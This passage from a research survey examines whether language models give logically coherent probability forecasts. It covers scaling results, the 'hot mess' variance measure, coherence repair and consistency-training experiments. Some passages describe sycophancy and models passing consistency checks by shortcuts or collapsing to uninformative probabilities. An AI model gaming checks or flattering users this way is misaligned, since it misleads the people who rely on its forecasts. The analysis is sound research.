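Many of the most consistent answers so far came from recent or large models, so incoherence might disappear as models advance. Whether it does depends partly on what changes. A model can have more parameters, more training or a different kind of training. Between generations, developers usually change the size, data and training methods all at once. Any given model can also spend more computation on an answer, by reasoning for longer or by answering several times.

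GPT-4 scores better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI changed too much between the two to tell which of these causes was responsible. Open model families are more useful for studying the effect of size, because developers release several sizes built in much the same way. The cleanest way to study the effect of training is to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, such as Qwen3-8B with OpenForecaster-8B.

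### Bayesian updating in larger models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models come closer to Bayes' rule when they receive evidence. It used five families of open models, with up to about 15 billion parameters. All the models were pre-trained to predict text but had not been trained further to act as chatbots, so the researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to particular words instead of asking them to state a probability.

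In one example, the text mentions a discussion of literature and continues "My favourite author is". The priors are the model's probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. The evidence is a statement that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The posteriors are the probabilities of the same two names when that statement comes before the sentence about the favourite author. The likelihoods are the probabilities of the words "social observers" when the text has already named each author as the favourite.

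A model could name countless other authors, so the researchers compared two at a time. For authors A and B and evidence E, Bayes' rule requires these two quantities to be equal:

expected update = ln( P(E given A) / P(E given B) )

observed update = ln( P(A given E) / P(B given E) ) − ln( P(A) / P(B) )

If a model assigns "social observers" four times the probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the expected update is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the evidence moves the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare from 1:2 to 2:1, the observed update is also ln 4, so the model has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

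The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such comparisons, covering novelists and nine other categories. The gradient is the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates, and should be 1. The table compares a small and a large model from each family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
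|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 → 1.6 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.2 → 12.0 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |

The BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and it rose with every step up in size except from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL. The rate of increase was similar across families, and for the pairs in the table it works out to between 0.10 and 0.12 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Models with a higher BCC also did better on four of six general tests of ability.

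Factors other than parameter count also matter. The Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters nearly matches the Pythia model with 12 billion and beats the GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion. Llama 3 is the newest of these families, and Meta trained it on far more text. Yet when Imran and colleagues tested versions of four Pythia models saved at different points in training, they found no statistically significant trend, though four models may be too few to detect one.

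A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved 40% as far as it should would have a perfect BCC of 1. All the models moved too little. Their gradients were 0.295 to 0.482, so evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplied them by only two to three on average. The larger GPT-2 model had a much higher BCC than the smaller one but a slightly lower gradient. The larger Llama model moved in the right direction barely more often than the smaller one.

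The researchers used a correlation because the mean squared difference between expected and observed updates, which they also tried, would give a perfect score to a model that assigned every word the same probability. Both of that model's updates would always be zero. They suggest that a similar problem explains why GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on Bayes' rule, since error measures can penalise more confident predictions, but this is still a hypothesis. BCC avoids the problem only because it does not measure whether the updates are the right size.

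It is also unclear that a perfect text predictor would score 1. The likelihoods come from texts that name the author first, and the posteriors from texts that give the evidence first, and no law of probability requires people to write these two kinds of text equally often. The updates fell furthest short when the model gave the wording of the evidence a low probability, which suggests that the result depends on the phrasing of the evidence as well as its meaning. So the finding is good evidence that updates become more orderly as pre-trained models grow to about 15 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence about larger models that have had extensive further training.

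### A test that larger models fail more often

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, also tested pre-trained models using their word probabilities, but found the opposite trend on two kinds of constraint. The table gives the share of examples that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Implication | Transitivity | Negation |
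|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 → 12 | 79.7% → 45.2% | 81.0% → 40.4% | 18.5% → 19.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1 → 8 | 68.7% → 50.0% | 52.7% → 35.2% | 23.1% → 22.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 → 14 | 82.8% → 64.1% | 76.4% → 56.4% | 17.2% → 20.9% |

The two Llama models also appear in the table of BCC scores, so the same pair became more coherent on one test and less coherent on the other.

The scoring explains much of this. In an implication example, the researchers compare "dog" and "mammal" as continuations of "A Golden Retriever is a". They rescale each word's probability to estimate how likely the word is to be an acceptable continuation, giving *p*₁ for "dog" and *p*₂ for "mammal". The implication fails only if "dog" is acceptable and "mammal" isn't. The researchers treat the two as independent, so the probability of failure is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂). A model passes if this is below 0.25, its value when both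 probabilities are 0.5.

A model that gives "dog" a probability below 0.25 therefore passes regardless of the probability it gives "mammal". A small model that has learned little about dogs can pass this way. A larger model that gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.5 to "mammal" scores 0.45 and fails.

Passing by default is only part of the explanation, because the order of the two probabilities also changed. The smallest Gemma model gave the broader word the higher probability in 65% of examples, compared with 30% for the largest. But people who write "A Golden Retriever is a" probably go on to write "dog" more often than "mammal", even though both are true. The rescaling treats the two words alike after the same opening, so it can't remove this difference. A model that learns to predict text better may therefore appear less consistent. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models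 are worse reasoners.

The negation results are harder to dismiss. A model passes only if it gives the same word a probability above 50% after a statement and below 50% after its negation, or the reverse. Random numbers would pass half the time. The models passed about a fifth of the time at every size, so they usually gave the word a probability above 50% in both cases or below 50% in both.

### The "hot mess" hypothesis

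Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent. He asked scientists he knew to list 60 machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and organisations. Five scientists then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he described as how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, fixed set of goals. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

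The ratings are evidence about opinions more than behaviour, and Sohl-Dickstein called the experiment a pilot. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. He also pointed out that a clever creature's plans may be harder for an observer to follow. A crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what it is doing.

He is also one of the researchers behind a study that replaced the rankings with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and divided their errors into two parts:

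error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The study defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is zero if a model always picks the same wrong option and high if it picks a different option each time.

Error-incoherence is a different property from probabilistic incoherence. Suppose Gemini had given 35% to a blockade of Taiwan and 88% to no blockade on every run. Its answers would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be zero, but a bettor could still make a guaranteed profit. GPT-OSS-120B's steady but contradictory forecasts of share returns came close to this. Error-incoherence is more like the random variation that researchers try to average out than like persistent incoherence.

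Random variation can be a small part of the problem. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecasts by asking exactly the same question four times instead of paraphrasing it. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the violations above 0.2 found earlier.

Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model improves in every way. The numbers in this table are invented.

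| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model counts as twice as incoherent even though its answers are steadier and closer to the truth. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection using the example of a nearly perfect model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is a thousandth of that. The model counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent because it has no variance. The objection is right that the measure doesn't show how steady or accurate a model is, but the measure is still useful for predicting whether a model's remaining mistakes will be repeatable.

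#### Task difficulty and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the errors on the easiest questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy.

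A clearer trend appeared in an artificial task, where small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Adding parameters reduced bias much faster than variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the larger models' remaining error.

#### Reasoning length

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen 3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Its most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of the errors on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and inconsistent answers.

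The researchers therefore also split the runs on each science question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. The same was true of programming runs with more actions.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily cause inconsistency, because an unusual turn early in a run may both lengthen the run and lead to an unusual answer. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts.

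### The trends side by side

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on questions with more than one good answer. It gave them the start of a number sequence that several rules could explain, and asked for the next number and, separately, for the rule. More capable models were much more likely to name a rule that produced the number they had given.

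The table puts this result beside the others.

| Study | Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Five pre-trained families | Parameters | Updates fit Bayes' rule better but remain too small |
| Imran and colleagues | Pythia | Amount of training | No significant trend |
| Richardson and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 (pre-trained) | Parameters | Worse on implication and transitivity, flat on negation |
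| Zhu and Griffiths | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 | Generation, parameters | Smaller errors, same biases |
| *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Generation | Better on three checks, no better on Bayes' rule |
| *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* | OpenAI models up to 2023 | Size and generation | Much better |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Qwen3-8B | Training on forecasts | Better on average, worse on negation |
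| Filbry and colleagues | Open models | Reasoning on or off | Much better on exact calculations |
| *Latent Coherence* | Seven leading models | Reasoning length | No clear relation |
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen 3 | Parameters | Variance's share of error falls on easy questions, tends to rise on the hardest |
| Hägele and colleagues | Four models or families | Natural reasoning length | Variance's share rises with length |
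| Hägele and colleagues | Four models or families | Reasoning allowance | Variance's share falls slightly for most |

Most of the rows about model size and generation show some improvement, with *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* as the main exception. But the rows measure such different things that a tally would be misleading.

#### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

Some of the conflict comes from the difference between counting violations and measuring their size. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B counted as incoherent about half the time under a strict threshold and hardly ever under a looser one. If a newer model halved the size of all its errors, the strict count might barely change.

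The frequency of incoherent answers and the average size of the error can rank two systems in opposite orders. *Beyond Calibration* compares Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each system gave one probability that a label applied to a passage and another that it did not. The two should sum to 1, but Jev's sum was off by more than 0.1 in 19% of pairs, compared with 12% for Qwen's stated probabilities. Qwen still had the larger average error, 0.122 against 0.064 for Jev, because its errors were much larger when they occurred.

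TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions, so Jev's lower average may be a benefit of that training. This is only weak evidence, because the two systems come from different companies and probably differ in many other ways.

A model that grows more confident as it learns more will tend to look more coherent, even if it is no better at relating one question to another, because there is less room for error near 0 and 1. Jev's average error was 0.142 when its probability for the label was within 0.2 of 0.5, but 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Jev's error still dropped on the log-odds scale, which magnifies differences near 0 and 1, so confidence alone didn't produce the drop.

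#### Switching reasoning on and reasoning for longer

The findings on reasoning are easier to reconcile. When the prompt contained all the numbers needed, turning reasoning on brought models' answers very close to those given by Bayes' rule. But in *Latent Coherence*, longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, either across models or across rewordings of the same question.

Comparing different questions doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because a hard question can both lengthen the reasoning and enlarge the contradiction. On questions with more reasoning, contradictions tended to be somewhat smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol (a correlation of −0.22) but larger for Claude Haiku 5.5 (+0.25).

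A calculation has one correct result, so a model's answers in separate conversations will agree if its reasoning reaches that result each time. A forecast usually has no single result that reasoning can reach. Each conversation may consider different reasons, and thinking longer in one doesn't give the model access to the others. That probably explains why o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks that Paleka and colleagues gave it.

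The conflict between *Latent Coherence* and *The Hot Mess of AI* may come mostly from different definitions of incoherence. *Latent Coherence* compares a model's answers to related questions, while *The Hot Mess of AI* compares repeated answers to one question. A model's answers to one question could scatter more when it reasons at length, even if its typical answers to related questions don't contradict each other more. *Latent Coherence* could also have missed a modest effect because it had only one run of each of three wordings, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* used at least 30 runs per question in most of its experiments.

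### How accuracy produces coherence

Larger models know more, and that alone should reduce their contradictions. Let *t* be the correct probability of X, and suppose a model gives *a* to X and *b* to "not X". The correct probability of "not X" is 1 − *t*. The gap in the model's answers can then be split into its two errors:

*a* + *b* − 1 = (*a* − *t*) + (*b* − (1 − *t*))

The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes, so

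|*a* + *b* − 1| ≤ |*a* − *t*| + |*b* − (1 − *t*)|

If a model's probabilities for a statement and its opposite are each within 5 percentage points of the correct value, their sum will be within 10 points of 100%. The model doesn't need to compare the two questions or recognise that they are opposites. For a settled fact, the correct probability is 100% or 0%, so a model that has learned the fact and answers both questions confidently will be almost perfectly coherent about it.

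The same reasoning covers a whole set of events. The correct probabilities are coherent, and the profit a bettor can guarantee against a model with capped stakes equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast. That profit therefore can't exceed the model's largest error on any one event. A fall in the profit could mean that models have become better at keeping their answers consistent with each other, or only that each answer has become more accurate.

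Incoherence also sets a minimum on error. Gemini's probabilities for a blockade of Taiwan and for no blockade added up to 123%, so its two errors add up to at least 23 points. At least one answer must be wrong by 11.5 points or more, whatever the correct probability was. But coherent answers can still be wrong, because errors can cancel. If the correct probability of X is 30%, a model that gives 90% to X and 10% to "not X" is coherent but wrong by 60 points both times.

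We need to measure accuracy and coherence on the same questions to tell whether accuracy explains all of the differences in coherence between models. *Latent Coherence* measures both, since its problems have exact answers.

| Model | Average contradiction (log-odds) | Average error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
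| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Differences in accuracy don't seem to fully explain differences in coherence. Claude Haiku 5.5's average error is about one and a half times GPT-6.1 Sol's, but its average contradiction is more than four times as large. GLM is much more accurate than Gemini but equally incoherent. However, many of the problems use words such as "usually", and a model that reads them differently from the problem's designer loses accuracy without contradicting itself. If that adds a similar amount to every model's error, the models will look closer in accuracy than they are, which weakens the comparison.

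The table also shows how wrong a coherent model can still be. The error in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers was about four times as large as the contradiction between them. Even on problems where the contradiction was at most 0.1, the seven models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

### Questions with no known answer

The bound still holds for an open forecasting question if *t* is the best probability anyone could give with the available information. But a model can't look up *t* or calculate it exactly, so accuracy is much less likely to make its answers agree.

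Recent results fit this expectation. The best models in *Latent Coherence*, which had all the evidence in their prompts, were far more consistent than the GPT-5.1 system that Yuan and colleagues tested on real events. Part of that difference probably comes from the older model, the separate news searches and the different ways of measuring errors.

The number sequences offer some evidence that models become more consistent for reasons other than greater accuracy. Several continuations were equally correct, so a model could have answered both questions correctly and still given a rule that didn't fit its number. More capable models gave mismatched answers less often. They may have been better at connecting the two questions, or they may just have used the same obvious pattern both times. Relying on an obvious pattern would help less with forecasts, which often have no obvious default.

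On share returns, newer models were not necessarily more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a lower guaranteed profit than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy may still have mattered. The best and worst Brier scores differed by 0.019. Because the Brier score squares errors, this gap means that the worst model was typically off by about 14 percentage points if the best model was close to the best possible forecast.

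GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent about returns years ahead than about the next day's returns, but its incoherence did not keep growing between 2 and 10 years. Andrews and Sarkar tested only this model on the multi-year questions, so their results can't show whether larger or newer models are more coherent on them.

When no outcomes are available, incoherence can still set a minimum on how wrong a model is. Each passage in *Beyond Calibration* had exactly one correct label out of three, so exactly a third of all the statements of the form "the label is X" were true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 38%, which is almost 5 points too high, and this can be calculated without knowing any of the correct labels. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops bounds on calibration from this kind of logical relation. These bounds can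 prove that a set of forecasts is miscalibrated, but a model that gives a third to every label would pass this check without having read the passages.

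## Ways of making a model's forecasts more consistent

The simplest way to get coherent forecasts is to ask for related ones together. This almost eliminated the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of share returns. But people don't always know in advance which questions are related, and different people may ask them in separate conversations. The alternatives are to adjust the answers afterwards or to train the model to give more consistent ones.

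### A repair that always improves the total

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; final version 2009) proves the main theorem about such adjustments. Any incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set that gets a better total score whatever happens. No such replacement exists if the forecasts are already coherent.

The theorem applies to proper scores, on which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is proper. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because saying 65% instead of 60% reduces their expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. The original proof also requires the score to change continuously with the forecast. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions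 for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) showed that a weaker condition is enough.

Suppose a model gives 0.5 to X and 0.6 to "not X". The logarithmic score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher is better. The best repair under this score changes the forecasts to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. This raises the combined score of the two forecasts by about 0.01, whether or not X happens.

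| Outcome | Forecast for X | Forecast for "not X" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happens | −0.11 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| X doesn't happen | +0.10 | −0.09 | +0.01 |

The total rises by 0.01 either way. This is also the guaranteed profit by the logarithmic measure, because the repaired probabilities are the prices that the bettor would set. The theorem guarantees only that the total improves, so the forecast for a single question can still get worse. If X happens, the repair made the forecast for X worse by lowering it from 50% to 45%. Similarly, if the best available probability of X was 60%, the original 50% was already too low and the repair moved it further away.

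A graph shows why the total always improves. With the forecast for X on one axis and the forecast for "not X" on the other, coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), the outcome if X happens, to (0, 1), the outcome if it doesn't. Moving the forecast (0.5, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.45, 0.55), brings it closer to both ends. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome, so by Pythagoras' theorem it falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. With more events, the coherent forecasts form a solid shape with the possible outcomes at its corners, and the improvement is at least the square of the distance moved. Predd and colleagues extend this argument to other proper scores by replacing squared distance with a more general measure.

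Repairing small contradictions improves the Brier score very little, because the gain depends on the square of the distance the forecasts move. Gemini's forecasts for Taiwan added up to 123%, so a repair would move each by 11.5 percentage points and reduce their average Brier score by about 0.013. If they had added up to 104%, the reduction would have been only 0.0004.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues used this kind of repair to build a forecaster. ArbitrageForecaster answers a question in four steps:

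1. It writes the related questions needed for a particular check, such as the opposite of the original question.
2. It asks an ordinary language model for a forecast on each question.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts.
4. It returns the new probability for the original question.

In the example above, it would return 0.45 for X. It discards the improved forecast for "not X", so the guarantee about the total no longer applies.

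The method doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose the ordinary model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it generates the second paraphrase, combines 0.6 and 0.7, and returns about 0.65. The two answers are still 10 percentage points apart.

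One remedy is to apply the method to its own output. For a check with two questions, each extra level doubles the number of forecasts needed, so answering one question with four levels can take 16 forecasts. This growth limited the experiments to a few setups based on GPT-4o mini. They used the negation and paraphrase checks with up to four levels, and ExpEvidence, the check based on the law of total probability, also with up to four.

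The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, and using more levels increased this improvement. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for ExpEvidence. Adjusting for paraphrases after adjusting for negations did not undo the improvement on negations. But the researchers found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

A model's forecasts of X and "not X" can be made consistent by roughly averaging the direct forecast of X with one minus the forecast of "not X". Averaging improves accuracy when the two estimates contain different random errors. But if both come from the same mistaken view of an election, for example, they are wrong in the same direction and their average will be too. Averaging can also make the direct forecast worse if the model is less accurate on the negated question.

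Dragonevskiy found that making a model's probabilities coherent could reduce its accuracy. The experiment took the probabilities that a small Qwen model gave to 412 factual claims, arranged in pairs, and moved each pair to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs that stated the same claim in two ways.

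That fall doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of correct answers isn't a proper score. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it 0.55 in one format and 0.35 in the other. If a probability above 0.5 counts as "true", only the first answer is right. The repair changes both to 0.45, which makes both wrong, even though the total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605.

### Repairing forecasts that were already coherent

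FutureSearch's reviews are a different kind of repair, because they revise forecasts that are coherent but implausible together. In its example, the company would slightly raise the 8% probability that Russia invades at least one European country besides Ukraine, and greatly lower the 7% probability that it invades Austria. The theorem can't justify this change, because no replacement for a coherent set of forecasts is certain to score better, so any improvement has to come from knowledge about the world.

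The table shows the four agents, out of nine, whose Brier scores improved by a statistically significant amount:

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5, in its developer's agent software | 0.0017 |

The other five improved by 0.0003 to 0.0014, which could be due to chance. The improvements are small, but among the leading agents, 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place. Among the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the average improvement was 0.0048.

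Agents whose forecasts moved more also tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch takes this to mean that inconsistent agents have more to fix. But weaker forecasters might gain more from any competent second opinion, whether or not it looks for inconsistencies. The company could test this by having the same model review each forecast without seeing the related ones. If the scores improved just as much, the gains would not be due to consistency.

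The amount of movement may still be useful for comparing forecasters before the outcomes are known. It ranked the agents much as accuracy did, and it distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs, compared with 22 for the Brier score. The reviewer worked through the questions in date order, so information from later questions couldn't affect earlier forecasts. The top-ranked agent's result is less certain because Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to when the questions were asked, although tests found no sign that it knew the answers. FutureSearch sells forecasting and the review step is part of its own system, so independent replication would be valuable.

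### Proposals to train for consistency

Repairing a model's forecasts leaves the model unchanged, so it will make the same kinds of errors next time. Training could in principle prevent them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many contradictions persist because standard training scores each answer separately, without checking whether answers to different questions agree. They count sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, as the same kind of failure.

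They propose scoring answers to related questions as a group. In the simplest version, the group scores 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and training tries to maximise

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score

where λ is the weight given to consistency. The rule can cover paraphrases, logical implications or questions that differ only in the user's stated opinion. They argue that this is practical because it is easier to recognise a contradiction than to write consistent answers, so existing models could do the scoring.

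Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect consistency score by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore want to keep an objective that rewards useful answers, or limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The model could also settle on the wrong answer, because when its answers to two versions of a question conflict, it can become consistent by changing either one. They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models built to study the problem.

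Andrews proposes penalising a model by the profit that a bettor with capped stakes could guarantee by betting against it. The penalty requires no outcomes or human ratings, because a program can generate events with known logical relations. The same events could appear in several wordings, and a second model could search for questions that expose contradictions. Andrews also proposes penalising inconsistent choices, for example in how a model divides a budget between goods at different prices.

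Neither proposal includes a training experiment. Andrews presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals, because a fully coherent model could still assign arbitrary probabilities.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy has tested a similar idea on small models, motivated by a theorem about models that learn only to predict text. Suppose half of the training texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author uses a formal style 80% of the time and an informal style 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. A perfect text predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor could sell a contract on the claim at 0.8, buy one at 0.2, and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

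More data or a larger model wouldn't remove this contradiction, because both numbers are correct predictions of the text. Style is evidence about who is writing, but a claim doesn't become more or less likely to be true because a user happens to ask about it formally. The theorem shows that better text prediction alone doesn't guarantee coherent answers, though it describes an artificial case, and further training as a chatbot could reduce the difference.

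In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions. Some runs added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against pairs of the model's answers. Each pair covered either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two question formats. The penalty reduced the median profit on new negation pairs from 0.331 to 0.003.

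But two of the four runs with the penalty became coherent by assigning probabilities that didn't track the truth, and they did no better than chance on questions that required the model to chain comparisons together. Dragonevskiy identified two forms of this failure. The model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

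The second experiment gave the bettor's penalty less weight and added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims with known answers. It also kept the best version of the model saved during each run. The table compares its results, averaged over ten runs, with those of the untrained model and two simpler kinds of training.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and accuracy penalty | Facts, accuracy penalty and bettor |
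|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Factual questions correct | 55% | 83% | – | 85% |
| Chained comparisons correct | 73% | 94% | – | 91% |

With both penalties, the model became much more coherent without losing accuracy on facts, and eight of the ten runs met the criterion for stability. The accuracy penalty alone made the model more consistent on negations, because it pushes the probabilities of a claim and its negation in opposite directions. Only the bettor improved consistency across question formats.

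Training on facts alone raised accuracy by 28 percentage points but did not make the model more coherent. Its violations of a rule about chained comparisons rose from 0.004 to 0.020. OpenForecaster-8B, however, became more consistent on average after training that rewarded only its forecasts. The effect of accuracy training on consistency may therefore depend on whether the training scores probabilities or just answers.

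The improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar wording. A Phi-3.5 model trained with both penalties almost never contradicted itself on the form of negation used in training. On a new form, the median profit rose to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained on facts alone. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original settings caused one of four runs to collapse. Four short runs with different weights did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

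Dragonevskiy's work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its experiments used template-based questions about things like capital cities and mountain heights, so they don't show that the method works on forecasts of real events.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Another approach is to train a model on the answers of a program that reasons correctly about uncertainty. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that Qiu and colleagues had trained this way to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and learns which one the user prefers. It has to work out from the user's preferred flights how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

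One version of Google's Gemma 2 9B was trained on the flights that users actually preferred. Another was trained on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the choices seen so far. On new examples, the version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' true preferences. Without either kind of training, the model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance.

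The program is a better teacher than the correct answers, even though it is sometimes wrong. In the early rounds, nobody could know the user's preferences, so the correct answer often looks arbitrary given the evidence. The program's recommendation is what a good reasoner would conclude from that evidence. But the 84% measures agreement with the same program that the model learned to imitate, so some advantage is expected.

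The models' mistakes and internal activity provide better evidence. When the model with the Bayesian teacher disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. The other trained model gave them 48% and 26%. The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, and the beliefs of the model with the Bayesian teacher were closer to the program's. Transferring these beliefs into the other model made its recommendations more Bayesian, but not as good as the first model's.

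This training seems to have changed the model's inferences about the user as well as its recommendations. The method requires a problem simple enough for a program to calculate the right answer, which is rarely possible for a political forecast. According to Andrews, however, Qiu and colleagues found that the benefits extended to new tasks. The flight experiments didn't test whether the model's stated probabilities for related events were coherent.

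### Passing the checks without knowing more

The crudest way to pass a consistency check is to give every event a probability of 50%, but a model could also learn a more sensible shortcut. Whenever a question contains "not", the model could estimate the probability for the positive version and subtract it from 100%. If it assigned 35% to a blockade of Taiwan, it would then assign 65% to no blockade. It would pass every negation check this way, but its 35% forecast would be no better than before.

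A single false assumption can make a model's forecasts wrong but still consistent with each other. A model that is too optimistic about a ceasefire, for example, may be wrong in matching ways about casualties, oil prices and sanctions. This weakens FutureSearch's argument that individually reasonable forecasts are unlikely to be coherent but wrong because their errors would all have to point in a coordinated direction. As an extreme case, Dragonevskiy points out that a bettor who relied only on logic could not exploit a consistent believer in a flat Earth.

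One safeguard is to measure how informative the probabilities are alongside their coherence. Dragonevskiy uses

1 − *H*(*p*) / *H*(0.5), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

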